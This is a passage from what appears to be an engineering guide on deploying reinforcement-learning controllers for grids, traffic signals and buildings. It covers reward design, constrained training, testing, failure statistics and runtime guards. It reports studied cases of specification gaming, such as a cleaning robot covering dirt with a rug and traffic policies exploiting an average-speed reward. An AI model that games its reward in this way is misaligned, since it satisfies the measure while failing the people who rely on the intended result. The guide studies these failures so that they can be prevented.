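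The weights matter as much as the penalty. *Quantifying the Energy Floor* (2026) gives comfort a weight of 0.2, and energy cost and carbon 0.4 each. The worst possible discomfort therefore lowers the reward by 0.2, which a controller can offset by cutting energy cost and carbon by a quarter of their range. Discomfort carries no penalty at any temperature while the building is empty, so a rule about protecting the pipes from frost would have to go somewhere else. The trained controller still had no comfort violations in the simulation, which shows that a reward that permits bad behaviour doesn't always produce it, particularly where good behaviour sacrifices little reward.

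*An experimental evaluation of Deep Reinforcement Learning algorithms for HVAC control* (2024) reported worse results in other simulated buildings. In some cases, the controller received a higher reward by allowing more discomfort. Temperatures went as much as 1.6°C above the comfort range and 2.4°C below it. The larger error occurred in summer, when the comfort range changes and the controller had trouble following it.

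Unlike the developers in these examples, Moumni, Alaoui and Kiouach did not know what their reward was until they audited their own software, as they report in *Silent Reward and Environment Defects in EV Charging Simulation Benchmarks* (2026). Their controllers send electric cars to charging stations on simulated street maps of Rabat and Tangier. The reward was supposed to include a penalty for long detours, equal to the distance in metres divided by 10,000. For two of the learned controllers, however, the program had already scaled the distance to between 0 and 1 before dividing it by 10,000, so a penalty that should have been 0.5 was about 0.00005.

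Nothing crashed, and the results looked plausible. A third learned controller received its distances in metres and kept the full penalty, which also made the comparison between the three controllers unfair. Another penalty should have applied once per rejection but applied at every time step, which inflated the rejection count by up to 125 times.

Moumni and colleagues did not separately measure how much the lost detour penalty changed the results, so the practical harm is unknown. But a Reward Report written from the design documents would have described a penalty that was effectively absent. Developers can catch such a fault by logging the size of each reward term during training, since a term that should reach 1 but never exceeds 0.0001 is easy to spot. The audit led to a checklist of eight such tests. When the team later regenerated its results, the checklist revealed two new defects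 but did not cover three other problems.

### Constrained training

Constrained training looks for the policy with the highest reward among those that keep some cost within a limit:

maximise J_R, subject to J_C ≤ d

J_R is the expected total reward, J_C is the expected cost and d is the limit. The usual method, named after the mathematician Lagrange, combines them into a single quantity:

L = J_R − λ(J_C − d)

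The multiplier λ is never negative and acts as a price on the cost. Training then alternates between the policy and the price:

1. Keep λ fixed and adjust the policy to increase L.
2. Run the new policy and measure J_C.
3. Add η(J_C − d) to λ, where η is a small step size. If the result is negative, set λ to zero.

Training raises the penalty weight while the policy exceeds the limit d and lowers it while the policy is below d. The developers choose d, which they can often take from the specification. *HetGPS* (2026), a method for charging electric cars, treats voltage as a constraint and adjusts its multiplier with a PID rule, the kind of formula that also controls building equipment. In its main experiments, the reward gives transformer overload zero weight, so an operator worried about the transformer would need to protect it some other way.

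*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) describes a small simulation in which a robot should carry four pieces of dirt to a bin. The reward comes from a sensor that counts cells without visible dirt, so the robot can also earn reward by covering dirt with a rug. When trained on the sensor alone, the robot covered two pieces and delivered none.

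Osei then added a fixed penalty for covering dirt and for ending a run with an undelivered piece, and gave the robot examples of genuine cleaning to learn from. The robot delivered two pieces and covered none, but it still finished the run carrying a third. The penalty discouraged the bad behaviour but did not rule it out. Osei proves that a hard cap on the number of these events would give a guarantee for every run, but did not train that version. Both versions require someone to identify the tricks beforehand.

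### Why a limit on an average does not protect equipment

The J_C in the formula is an average over time and over many runs, whereas most equipment limits apply at every moment. Suppose a feeder, a cable that supplies part of a distribution grid, has a limit of 100 amperes. A learned controller keeps the current at 75 amperes for 90% of the time and at 125 for the other 10%. The average is

0.9 × 75 + 0.1 × 125 = 80 amperes

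If the developers constrain the average current to at most 100 amperes, this policy satisfies the constraint by 20 amperes. Step 3 then reduces λ, eventually to zero, at which point training no longer discourages high current, even though the feeder is overloaded for 2.4 hours a day. In the notation of the previous section, the rule is Always (current ≤ 100), and the policy's robustness margin is −25 amperes.

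A better constraint measure counts only the excess above 100 amperes. Its average here is 0.1 × 25 = 2.5 amperes, so with an allowed average of d = 0, the penalty weight keeps rising until the excess disappears. Since the excess is never negative, an average of exactly zero means no measured step broke the limit. In practice, training brings the average close to zero but not all the way, and only under the simulated conditions.

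Developers may also loosen the constraint to make training easier. For example, a constraint that lets the controller exceed a limit at most 1% of the time allows about 88 hours of violations a year, which could all come in the same heatwave.

Some limits can be exceeded for a short time. A cable warms up gradually, so its owner may accept 125 amperes for ten minutes, and the specification should then state both the current and the duration. A protective relay set to trip at 120 amperes will trip even if the daily average is lower. For limits like the relay's, the system has to check each action before it reaches the equipment, for example by masking actions that would break the rule ("Limiting a controller's actions while it runs").

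Taking a rule out of the reward can also simplify training. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues describe a design that enforces indoor air quality outside the policy, so the building gets its required ventilation whatever the policy has learned. The developers also have one fewer reward weight to choose.

### Repairing a reward from feedback

Developers usually repair a bad reward by hand. They train a policy, watch what it does, edit the formula and start again. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, automate part of this:

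1. Train a policy on the current reward.
2. Record runs of that policy and of a reference policy, which can be mediocre.
3. Ask a person which run is better, for many pairs.
4. Train a second neural network to add a correction to the original reward so that it agrees with those answers. The method prefers to lower the score of the worse run, and mostly leaves the reward alone where it already agreed with the person.
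5. Repeat with the corrected reward.

One of their four tests was a highway merge in which rewarding mean speed as a proxy leads a fleet of automated cars to block the ramp. The reference policy imitated a few runs of simulated human driving. Each round compared each of 19 runs of one policy with each of 19 runs of the other, for a total of 361 pairs. Training on the repaired reward produced a policy that did better than the reference policy on the intended goal.

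The traffic results were the least decisive of the four tests, however. In the other three, the method had a statistically significant lead over every competing method at some stage. It never had one in traffic, where after two updates it only matched a method that learns a reward from comparisons alone. Feedback clearly helped at the merge, but it's not clear that starting from the hand-written reward helped, except by making the results steadier from one round to the next.

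No person judged any of these runs. A program that knew the intended goal supplied the answers, with some random errors. At a minute per pair, a traffic engineer would need six hours for each round, and would make mistakes. In the one test where the researchers varied the error rate, a small grid puzzle, doubling the noise made the results worse. (That is roughly the difference between getting a pair right 90% of the time and 75%.)

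Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also construct a case in which repair stops too early. Once the new policy beats the reference, people's answers agree with the reward, so nothing prompts a further correction even if a much better policy exists. People can also judge only what the simulator shows them. If it has no pedestrians, as at the hypothetical junction, comparing its runs will never reveal that pedestrians wait too long.

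### Would better rewards be enough?

A developer could reply that all these failures come from poorly chosen rewards and that better ones would fix them. Several results support this argument. Rewarding outflow instead of speed turned a policy that was worse than human drivers into one that was 16% better, and a bonus for leaving got the stationary cars moving. Four of the nine faulty proxies that Pan and colleagues tested did not harm the intended goal.

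But these repairs were easy only after someone noticed the problem. Average speed was an accepted benchmark measure before Cui and colleagues showed that a policy could manipulate it. A team that tested only small networks at the merge would have seen sensible driving and approved the reward.

Even with a good reward, training can also fail to find a good policy. Cui and colleagues moved from their short merge to a simulated stretch of Interstate 696 in Michigan, about eight kilometres long, and kept the outflow reward. Trained on the whole road, the policy let only 367 vehicles an hour out, compared with 937 for simulated human drivers. It let only 562 an hour in, much like the policies that manipulate average speed. With the same reward, training it to control only the cars near the junction raised the outflow to 1,013 vehicles an hour.

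Nor does even a perfect reward keep up when the rules change, as they did at the junction.

Improving the reward is therefore worthwhile for expressing preferences, but hard limits still need separate protection. Even with a good reward, operators need to check each new release. If a supplier keeps the reward but installs a larger network, the merge experiment suggests treating the result as a new controller and measuring commute times, pedestrian waits or room temperatures directly before it goes into service.

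## Testing a controller before it operates equipment

The surest way to learn how a new controller behaves on a network is to let it run the network, but that exposes the public to the very faults the test should find. Operators therefore start where mistakes are harmless and extend the controller's authority as it passes each stage. For the hypothetical junction, a reasonable sequence would be:

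| Stage | What runs | Condition for passing |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | Nothing yet | Every known hazard has a written rule, an owner and at least one test |
| Simulation | The policy on a simulated street | Over a year of traffic that the developers kept out of training, the hard limits hold and vehicle delay is no worse than today |
| Deliberately difficult cases | The same, with broken detectors, closed roads and crowds | The hard limits hold in every case, or the operator rules out service in that condition and can detect it |
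| Hardware in the loop | The real signal cabinet, wired to a simulated street | Commands arrive on time, and a lost connection brings in the fallback controller |
| Shadow mode | Live detectors, but no control of the lights | No proposed action breaks a rule, and live inputs stay within the range already tested |
| Limited live trial | The real lights, for a few hours a day with staff watching | The hard limits hold, and measured waits match the simulated ones |

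The fallback controller is a simpler, already validated program that takes over when the learned one stops. A retrained policy has to start again from the simulation stage because a pass applies only to the policy that was tested. "A deployed case: variable speed limits on Interstate 24" describes a real release, and "Legal duties, standards and accountability" covers official testing guidance.

### Hazard analysis when nobody can read the policy

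System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA, treats accidents as failures of control and not just as chains of broken parts. SAE's *System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) Standard for All Industries* (2025), from an engineering standards body, defines its terms and steps. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazardous states that could lead to them. They then take each control action and consider four ways in which it could create a hazard. For the action "give the side street a green light", these might be:

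- The controller never gives the green, and the queue reaches the tram tracks.
- It gives the green while people are still crossing.
- It gives the green too late, when the queue is already on the tracks.
- It ends the green before the queue has cleared.

The next step is to work out why the controller might do any of these things. With a hand-written program, analysts can read the code, but a neural network gives them little to read. Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026), in *RL-STPA*, replace the reading with experiments:

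1. Divide the task into phases and build a separate test for each.
2. Run the trained policy in each phase and record how close it comes to its limits.
3. Repeat the runs while varying the conditions, such as wind, sensor noise and delays.
4. Match the failures to the unsafe actions on the list.
5. Restrict the controller to conditions in which it did well, or change its training and start again.

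They tried the method on a simulated delivery drone, not on infrastructure. In the phase they report, the drone had to fly around a tree while staying at least 0.25 metres from it.

| Wind (metres per second) | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 2.25 | 100% |
| 4.5 | 95% |
| 9 | 55% |
| 18 | 40% |

The success rate was 90% with a cluster of three trees and no wind. Senczyszyn and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to steering that was too weak or too strong.

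They conclude that the drone is safe to deploy in conditions close to its training, with wind up to 4.5 metres per second. Their own results make this hard to accept, because even in calm air with a single tree, the drone came within 0.25 metres of the tree. The runs where this happened still counted as successes because the drone reached the other side. A test of the junction could go wrong in the same way if it counted vehicles served and ignored how long pedestrians waited.

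The experiment found a weakness that a test in calm air would have missed. Senczyszyn and colleagues added wind to the training and changed the reward, but did not report how the new policy performed, so it is still unclear whether the method also helps to repair such weaknesses.

A limit such as "wind up to 4.5 metres per second" belongs in the assumptions column of the inventory of rules, so that the operator knows what to measure once the controller is in service.

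### Keeping a simulated grid running for a month

Most published results for learned grid controllers come from simulation. *RL2Grid* (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, 2025) is a standard set of tests built with grid operators from France, Britain and Germany. The controller has to keep a simulated transmission grid running for a month, in five-minute steps. A run ends early if the grid cannot meet demand or splits into islands. The survival rate is the average share of the month that the grid lasted.

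In the main tests, the controller relieves overloaded lines by switching lines or changing how equipment connects inside substations. Marchesini and colleagues trained it with three widely used algorithms. DQN estimates the value of each action and picks the best, PPO adjusts the probabilities of actions in small steps, and SAC also rewards the controller for varying its actions.

Each algorithm ran alone and with two hand-written heuristics based on operators' practice. The idling rule does nothing while every line is below 95% of its capacity, and otherwise runs the policy. The restoring rule uses the same threshold, but while every line is below it, the rule returns the grid to its original layout, one substation at a time.

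| Grid | Algorithm | Alone | With idling rule | With restoring rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 substations | DQN | 0.07 | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| | PPO | 0.74 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| | SAC | 0.17 | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| 118 substations | DQN | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| | PPO | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| | SAC | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| 118 substations, with random outages and batteries | DQN | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| | PPO | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
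| | SAC | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.19 |

The best result on a 118-substation grid is 0.28, meaning the grid lasted about eight days on average. A method that looks nearly perfect on the small grid can therefore do poorly on a larger one. The heuristics also strongly affect results. With DQN on the small grid, the idling rule alone raised survival from 0.07 to 0.86, so an operator should test the exact combination of policy and rules that will go into service.

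These scores could be improved. Marchesini and colleagues stopped every training run after 48 hours, whatever the size of the grid. *Learning to Run Power Networks* (Zetto, Schäfer and Huang, 2026) tests a controller that tries out sequences of actions in a simulator before choosing one. On a 14-substation grid, it survived 98.43% of the month on average, but the paper does not test a larger grid. The figure is also too favorable, because it averages the best result that each of four training runs reached at any point, and those peaks are partly luck. Developers can avoid this by choosing a version of the policy on one set of scenarios and scoring it on another.

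Even a survival rate of 0.99 means a blackout in one month out of 50, or about one every four years, if blackouts happen on average halfway through the month.

Marchesini and colleagues also tested constrained training, with the adjustable penalty described in the previous section. The resulting controllers did badly even on the small grid, and they overloaded lines more severely than controllers trained without constraints. The researchers suspect that the constraints made the task too hard to learn. If a supplier says it trained a controller with safety constraints, the operator still has to check whether the controller obeys them.

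### When the simulator has the wrong numbers

Every simulator contains errors. For instance, old cables may lack accurate records, so nobody knows their exact impedance, which determines how much the voltage changes along them. *Deep reinforcement learning based voltage control revisited* warns that such errors can lead to suboptimal policies.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues at New Mexico State University and ISO New England, the region's grid operator, measured the effect in *Implementing Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Grid Voltage Control in Real-World Power Systems* (2024). They trained voltage controllers on deliberately faulty models and tested them on accurate ones. In the worst model, every line's impedance was wrong by a random amount of up to 20% in either direction.

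In this study, errors in the model hardly affected voltage safety. On a synthetic grid with 200 buses (connection points), the controllers still brought voltages back into range, typically with a single action. The errors mattered more when the reward also favored low power losses, because they made the controllers worse at reducing those losses.

Shi and colleagues then used ISO New England's own model, simplified from about 21,000 buses to 1,200. They trained a controller on 20 selected outages and tested it on ten others. It corrected the voltage violations with one action in all 5,000 test scenarios.

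Every controller in the study ran only in simulation, despite the "Real-World" in the title. The accurate network was a second simulation. The impedance tests also used only the two smaller grids, so they don't show how well the New England controller would work with wrong line data.

Tests should count a controller's actions as well as its violations. Tap changers, the switches that adjust a transformer's voltage, wear out with use. In the study, one controller moved all 17 of them in 2,605 of 10,000 test cases. When Shi and colleagues added a reward for leaving equipment alone, the controller made fewer adjustments and still controlled the voltage.

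In *Robustness of Reinforcement Learning-Based Congestion Management in Low-Voltage Grids*, Hoppe, Bouchkati and colleagues (2026) found that wrong line data did more harm. Their controller relieves congestion in a neighbourhood grid by reducing solar output, car charging and heat-pump use. The layout comes from a real German grid, and the loads are simulated for a future year. The policy acts only when another program detects a problem.

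| | Accurate line data | Line data with typical errors of 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in the size of violations | 98.9% | 79.6% |
| Cases still in violation afterwards | 60 | 301 |
| Violations that the first program missed | 4 | 119 |

Without any control, 726 cases were in violation. Realistic noise in the meters made almost no difference, with a reduction of 98.8%.

Errors of about 5% did more harm here than errors of up to 20% did in the other study. One likely reason is that this controller measures only 10% of the buses. It has to infer the rest from patterns it learned in the simulator, so a wrong model makes it misjudge the present state of the grid as well as the effects of its actions. Chance may also have contributed. Hoppe and colleagues seem to have drawn a single set of errors, which happened to make the lowest voltages look higher than they were, so the controller cut too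 little power. Another set might have made it cut too much. Repeating the test with many sets would show an operator the range of outcomes.

### Deliberately difficult cases

Random scenarios are a poor way to find rare failures. Grid operators already plan for the loss of any single component, a standard called N-1 security. The 118-substation grids have 186 lines each, so a tester can simulate every single-line outage and could also simulate all 17,205 pairs. Marchesini and colleagues recommend that future tests either cover single failures exhaustively or use an adversary that searches for the outages a particular controller handles worst.

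Changed layouts deserve particular attention because networks change throughout a controller's life. In *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control*, de Jong, Viebahn and Shapovalova (2025) trained policies to imitate slow but effective programs that search for the best switching action. Some policies were plain neural networks, which receive all the measurements as one long list. Others were graph neural networks, which also use the connections between pieces of equipment. The tests included two single-line outages that never occurred in the training data.

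| | Plain network | Best graph network |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the same action as the search program, familiar layouts | 76.6% | 78.5% |
| Chose the same action, unfamiliar outages | 34.7% | 65.1% |
| Days completed without collapse, familiar outages | 86.3% | 87.8% |
| Days completed without collapse, unfamiliar outages | 83.7% | 88.0% |

The plain network's agreement with the search program fell by more than half, yet it completed almost as many days as before. Several actions can often relieve the same overload, so the network can differ from the search program and still choose well. Agreement with an expert is therefore a weak pass condition, and a tester should measure whether the grid keeps operating. Training on the unfamiliar outages still raised the graph network's share of completed days to 92.7%.

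Gao, Orfanoudakis and colleagues (2026), in *Topology-Aware Graph Reinforcement Learning for Energy Storage Systems Optimal Dispatch*, studied controllers that charge and discharge batteries on a distribution grid. Compared with an optimiser that knew the day's prices and demand in advance, the controllers saved roughly 75% as much money on a 34-bus grid and 55% as much on a 69-bus grid. After the researchers moved one or two connections, most results changed little, but one design's savings fell from 73% to about 55% of the optimiser's on two of the new layouts.

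Controllers performed much worse when moved to the other grid. Those trained on the small grid achieved about 30% on the large one. Those trained on the large grid achieved about 50% on the small one, where one design made electricity cost more than if the batteries had sat idle. Voltage violations increased in both cases.

A model that predicts a grid's state may transfer to a changed grid more easily than one that controls it. The model in *Towards Generalization of Graph Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (2025) remained accurate for most single outages it had not been trained on. These results suggest retesting a controller after even a small rewiring, and retraining it before moving it to a different network.

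### What a proof can cover

Tests cover only the cases that somebody runs. Formal verification tries to prove that a controller obeys a rule in every case that fits the stated assumptions. *Closing the Loop* (2026) explains that a verification problem has to specify the neural network, the possible starting states, the equations for how the system changes, the range of disturbances, the number of time steps and the states that count as unsafe.

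A water tank shows how such a proof works. Suppose the level must stay below 5 metres and starts somewhere between 4.0 and 4.5. Rain adds between 0.10 and 0.20 metres per step. Verification software analyses the network and proves that, at any level in the relevant range, it pumps out between 0.12 and 0.18 metres per step. The highest possible level after one step is then

4.5 + 0.20 − 0.12 = 4.58 metres

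Each further step can add 0.08 metres. After six steps the level is at most 4.98 metres, but after seven it could be 5.06, so the proof covers six steps. The controller may well be safe for longer, because it probably pumps harder when the tank is fuller, which these crude bounds ignore. Analysing narrow ranges of levels separately gives tighter bounds but takes more computation.

The proof does not cover a storm that adds 0.30 metres per step, or a worn pump that moves less water than the equations assume. It also does not help if the rule itself is wrong, like the altered tank rule in the first section that allowed water to reach the brim.

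Some methods avoid the limit on time steps by finding a condition, such as "the car can still stop in time", that remains true after every permitted action. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) gives proofs of this kind for straight-line highway driving. The neural network must either pass a check against the conditions in the proof or run behind a monitor that enforces them. The paper also warns that a controller can behave unsafely when the simulation doesn't match the assumptions of the proof.

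System size also limits what can be proved. *A New Neural Network Paradigm for Scalable and Generalizable Stability Analysis* (2025) proves its stability results only for small power systems and tests medium-sized ones, because the computation grows so quickly. It argues that successful proofs on the small systems and successful tests on the medium-sized ones make a guarantee for the latter almost certain, which is a reasonable extrapolation but not a proof.

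A proof also applies only to the policy that the software analysed, so a controller that retrains every night needs a new proof every night.

### Real hardware, live data and limited authority

A hardware-in-the-loop test connects the actual control equipment to a simulated network that runs in real time. An ordinary simulator usually delivers every measurement at once and carries out every command exactly, whereas real equipment has delays, lost messages and clocks that are out of sync. If data from the side-street detectors arrives 20 seconds late, the policy may end a green light while the queue is still growing. Testers can also unplug cables and restart the cabinet, which they could hardly do on a live street. Hoppe and colleagues list such tests among the next steps for their controller.

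Shadow mode adds real measurements. The hotel cooling system described earlier has 104 units and makes a decision every five minutes, so a full day in shadow mode produces 29,952 valve commands for staff to examine. They can look for missing inputs, commands that break a rule, and live data unlike the training data.

Staff cannot observe the effect of the learned controller's commands, because another controller is running the building. Suppose the learned controller issues a command to close a valve at 14:00, but the existing system keeps it open. At 15:00 the room is cool, and the learned controller continues from a good temperature that its own command might not have produced, so it never has to recover from its own mistakes. Staff can use a simulator to estimate what would have happened, but that reintroduces the simulator's errors.

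A limited live trial is the first test in which the controller's actions have real consequences. At the junction, the new controller might run the lights from 10:00 to 15:00 on weekdays and keep the length of each green within five seconds of the existing plan. Alternating days between the old controller and the new one helps separate the new controller's effect from the effects of weather and traffic. Good results at midday don't show what will happen in the evening peak, so the operator should extend the hours in steps and apply the same pass conditions at each step.

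### How much evidence is enough

Suppose a controller runs for n hours without a dangerous failure. If failures occur independently at a constant rate λ, the probability of seeing none in that time is e^(−λn). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability drops to 5%:

λ = ln(20) / n ≈ 3 / n

The operator needs about 3 million hours without a failure, or 342 years for one unit, to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one per million hours. A single failure raises the requirement to about 4.7 million hours.

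IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, provides a scale for comparison. It grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4. Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?* explains that the standard judges a function in continuous use by its dangerous failures per hour. For a function that acts only when something goes wrong, *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508 6* (2024) gives the bands as failures per demand. The table shows how much failure-free testing would place a function below the top of each band:

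| SIL | Dangerous failures per hour | Hours of testing | Years for one unit | Failures per demand | Demands to test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 30 |
| 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 342 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 300 |
| 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,425 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 3,000 |
| 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 300 million | about 34,000 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 |

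Schneider Electric's *Average Frequency of Dangerous Failure* points out that the failure rates of all the parts in a safety function add up. If a sensor and a circuit breaker already use half of the allowance for SIL 2, the controller must stay within one failure per 2 million hours, which would take 685 years to show.

A large fleet shortens the wait by less than its total hours suggest. A thousand junctions with the same policy accumulate 3 million hours in 125 days, but the formula assumes independent hours, and identical policies share the same faults. If one junction's controller mishandles a snowstorm, the others may too, so the storm is closer to one test than to a thousand. If the 125 days run from May to September, the test includes no snow. Simulated hours are easy to accumulate, but they bound the failure rate only in the simulator.

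By the same arithmetic, 20 successful drone flights out of 20 are compatible with a failure rate of up to 14%. The New England controller's 5,000 scenarios involved only ten new outages. If the outage determines success, ten out of ten allows a failure rate of up to 26%, and that bound holds only if the researchers picked the outages at random. A controller that changes its policy every night never has more than 24 hours of evidence for any one policy. Even with no failures, the lowest upper bound this can support is one failure every eight hours.

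The comparison with IEC 61508 is also loose. Its failure calculations mainly concern random hardware faults, such as a component burning out. A frozen policy doesn't wear out, and its failures come from situations its training handled badly. For software, the standard relies heavily on how the developers specified, wrote and checked the program, so a long record without failures would not normally qualify a learned controller for a SIL by itself.

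This is why engineers usually keep the strictest safety functions outside the learned part. In the feeder example from the previous section, a protective relay disconnects the feeder at 120 amperes. Suppose the learned controller causes a dangerous overload less than once per 1,000 hours, and the relay fails to trip less than once per 1,000 overloads. If the two fail independently, a dangerous overload goes uninterrupted less than once per million hours. Verifying the controller's rate takes 3,000 hours of testing, or 125 days, and verifying the relay's rate takes 3,000 trips. This is far more practical than testing for 342 years, although the two bounds together give somewhat less than 95% confidence.

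The relay is also much easier to check, because it responds to one measured current and engineers can inject that current on a test bench. Retraining the controller doesn't change the relay or invalidate its tests. The arrangement depends on the relay being independent of the controller, and a faulty current sensor that feeds both would defeat it. Each trip cuts off customers, so the operator still needs a controller that rarely causes one.

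## Limiting a controller's actions while it runs

A runtime guard acts earlier than the protective relay described in the previous section. It checks every action the policy proposes before it reaches the equipment, and blocks or changes any that would break a rule. Some guards are a single line of code, while others solve an optimisation problem at every step.

### Masking and clipping

Action masking suits a controller that chooses from a list. Suppose a grid policy gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to three substation layouts, and a power-flow calculation shows that the first would overload a line. The mask sets the first probability to zero and rescales the others to 0.6 and 0.4. A masked action can never reach the equipment, but the mask may be wrong. The overload rule, for example, relies on a power-flow model with accurate line data. A rule about the action itself, such as a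 15-second minimum green time at a traffic signal, needs no model.

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes software that uses a model to compute the mask. The software calculates the risk of every action in every state and blocks actions whose risk exceeds a threshold. In a small simulated world with slippery floors and lava, thresholds of 1% and 0.1% prevented most but not all accidents.

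Clipping suits a controller whose action is a number. The hotel cooling system of Ali and colleagues limits how fast a valve can move:

new command = clip(previous command + clip(proposal − previous command, ±10), 0 to 100)

If the valve is 40% open and the policy proposes 85%, the inner clip cuts the change from 45 points to 10, and the valve moves to 50%. Reaching 85% takes five cycles, or 25 minutes. The formula guarantees gradual movement without a model of the building. It doesn't guarantee a comfortable room, because the policy can still slowly close the valve when the room is hot. It also delays correct commands as much as wrong ones.

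The home-heating trial in *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* used a fixed minimum thermostat setting of 17°C in occupied houses. A house can still get colder than that if its furnace breaks, because the limit applies only to the setting.

Projection extends clipping to several limits at once by choosing the nearest action that satisfies them all. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues report that a projection layer still allowed a voltage violation of about 1% of nominal, and conclude that such a layer gives no hard guarantee without a fallback.

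### Why a guard must look ahead

Suppose a feeder can import at most 100 kW from the grid, and a battery must cover any demand above that. The battery holds 60 kWh, can charge or discharge at up to 50 kW, and has no losses. Electricity is expensive in hour 1, so the policy outputs a command to discharge at 20 kW.

| Hour | Demand | Battery must supply | Stored at start, if it discharges in hour 1 | Stored at start, if it waits |
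|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 kW | 0 kWh | 60 kWh | 60 kWh |
| 2 | 120 kW | 20 kWh | 40 kWh | 60 kWh |
| 3 | 140 kW | 40 kWh | 20 kWh | 40 kWh |

The proposed action is legal in hour 1 and leaves a legal action for hour 2. In hour 3 the battery must supply 40 kWh but has only 20, so the feeder exceeds its limit whatever the controller does. A guard that checks only the current hour would have approved the hour 1 action that caused this.

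A better guard works backwards from later requirements. The battery must start hour 3 with at least 40 kWh, so it must start hour 2 with at least 60 kWh. The proposal would leave only 40 kWh, so the guard rejects it and leaves the battery alone. The safe set is the set of states from which a controller can still obey the rules, and a guard has to keep the system inside it. A battery with 40 kWh at the start of hour 2 is outside the safe set, even though it hasn't broken a rule yet.

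Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, also distinguish safety layers that try to prevent a violation only at the next step from model predictive safety filters, which plan ahead as model predictive control does. Such a filter allows an action only if later actions can then bring the system to a state known to be safe. It requires a model of the equipment, a bound on the model's errors and enough computing time.

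If demand in hour 3 is 150 kW, even the waiting battery falls 10 kWh short. A guard could allow for an extra 10 kW in hours 2 and 3, but the battery would then need to hold 80 kWh at the start of hour 2. Hour 1 has only 10 kW of spare import capacity, so the battery can reach 70 kWh at most. The guard would therefore permit no action, and the operator would need another measure, such as paying customers to use less.

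Looking ahead also helps when a person makes the final decision. In *Runtime Consultants*, Fisman and Sudit (2025) point out that an alarm at the moment of violation may come too late to be useful. They instead propose a system that recommends the next actions that keep the best outcome possible, and recalculates if the person does something else.

### Shields built from written rules

A shield is a guard that software derives from a specification in temporal logic. Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate it with a pump in a mine, where water can cause a flood and methane can cause an explosion. The specification contains two guarantees:

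- If the water is high, the pump runs at the next step.
- If methane is present, the pump is off at the next step.

It also assumes that two steps of pumping bring the water down, and that high water and methane never occur together.

The software treats this as a game in which the mine can produce any sensor readings that the assumptions allow, and the controller responds. The safe set contains the states from which the controller can always keep its guarantees, and the shield replaces any action that would leave this set. If the water is high and the policy would switch the pump off because electricity is expensive, the shield switches it on. When there is neither high water nor methane, the policy can pump whenever electricity is cheap.

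The guarantee holds for any policy, but only while the assumptions are true. If high water and methane do occur together, every action breaks a rule and the original shield has no defined response. The method also needs true-or-false statements such as "the water is high", which can describe voltages or flows too crudely.

### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function works directly with continuous quantities. It is a function h that is positive on the safe side of a limit and zero at the limit. The guard permits only actions that satisfy

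dh/dt ≥ −αh

where dh/dt is how fast the margin changes and α is a positive constant. Far from the limit, the margin may shrink quickly. Close to the limit it may shrink only slowly, and at the limit it may not shrink at all.

Suppose an operator wants to keep a reserve in a battery, and h is the stored energy above that reserve. Discharging at P kilowatts lowers h by P kilowatt-hours per hour, so with α = 2 per hour the condition becomes P ≤ 2h. The guard cuts a proposed 60 kW discharge to 40 kW when 20 kWh remain above the reserve, and to 10 kW when 5 kWh remain.

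Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues note that these functions require knowledge of the equipment or data from it, usually assume continuous time, and don't guarantee that the equipment can carry out the required action. The battery illustrates each problem:

- An unmodelled drain of 5 kW continues after the guard has stopped all discharging, and takes the battery below its reserve.
- If the guard recalculates only once an hour, a permitted 40 kW uses 40 kWh when only 20 are available.
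- If the feeder needs at least 15 kW from the battery, no action satisfies both requirements once h falls below 7.5 kWh.

### Switching to a fallback controller

A monitor can also replace the learned controller instead of correcting its actions. At the hypothetical junction, suppose the side-street queue is 55 metres long and grows by half a metre per second during a red light. The learned controller proposes another 20 seconds of green for the main road. The fallback, a fixed-time plan, needs up to 40 seconds to give the side street a green. If the monitor allows the proposal and switches afterwards, the queue could reach

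55 + 10 + 20 = 85 metres

which is past the tram tracks at 80 metres. The monitor therefore switches now, and the queue stops at 75 metres or less.

*Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) states that this kind of guarantee requires the system to start in a state that the fallback can handle, and the monitor to replace any action it cannot verify. Meeting these requirements takes a model of how the queue grows and good evidence about the fallback. The fallback can also go out of date. If new housing makes the queue grow by one metre per second, the queue could still reach 95 metres even with an immediate switch to the fallback at 55 metres.

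The hotel system has a much looser switch, which returns a unit to shadow mode when the measured violation rate reaches 60%. This would catch a gross failure but could not enforce a hard limit. The section "Stopping, correcting and returning a controller to service" covers who may order a stop, and the guards on Interstate 24 have their own section.

### Linking a proof to a runtime monitor

A proof about a controller is only useful while the controller is running if someone can tell whether the proof's assumptions still hold. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (Fulton and Platzer, 2018) introduced Justified Speculative Control, which uses two monitors to link a computer-checked proof to a learned policy. The method for generating such monitors already existed, but applying it to reinforcement learning was new.

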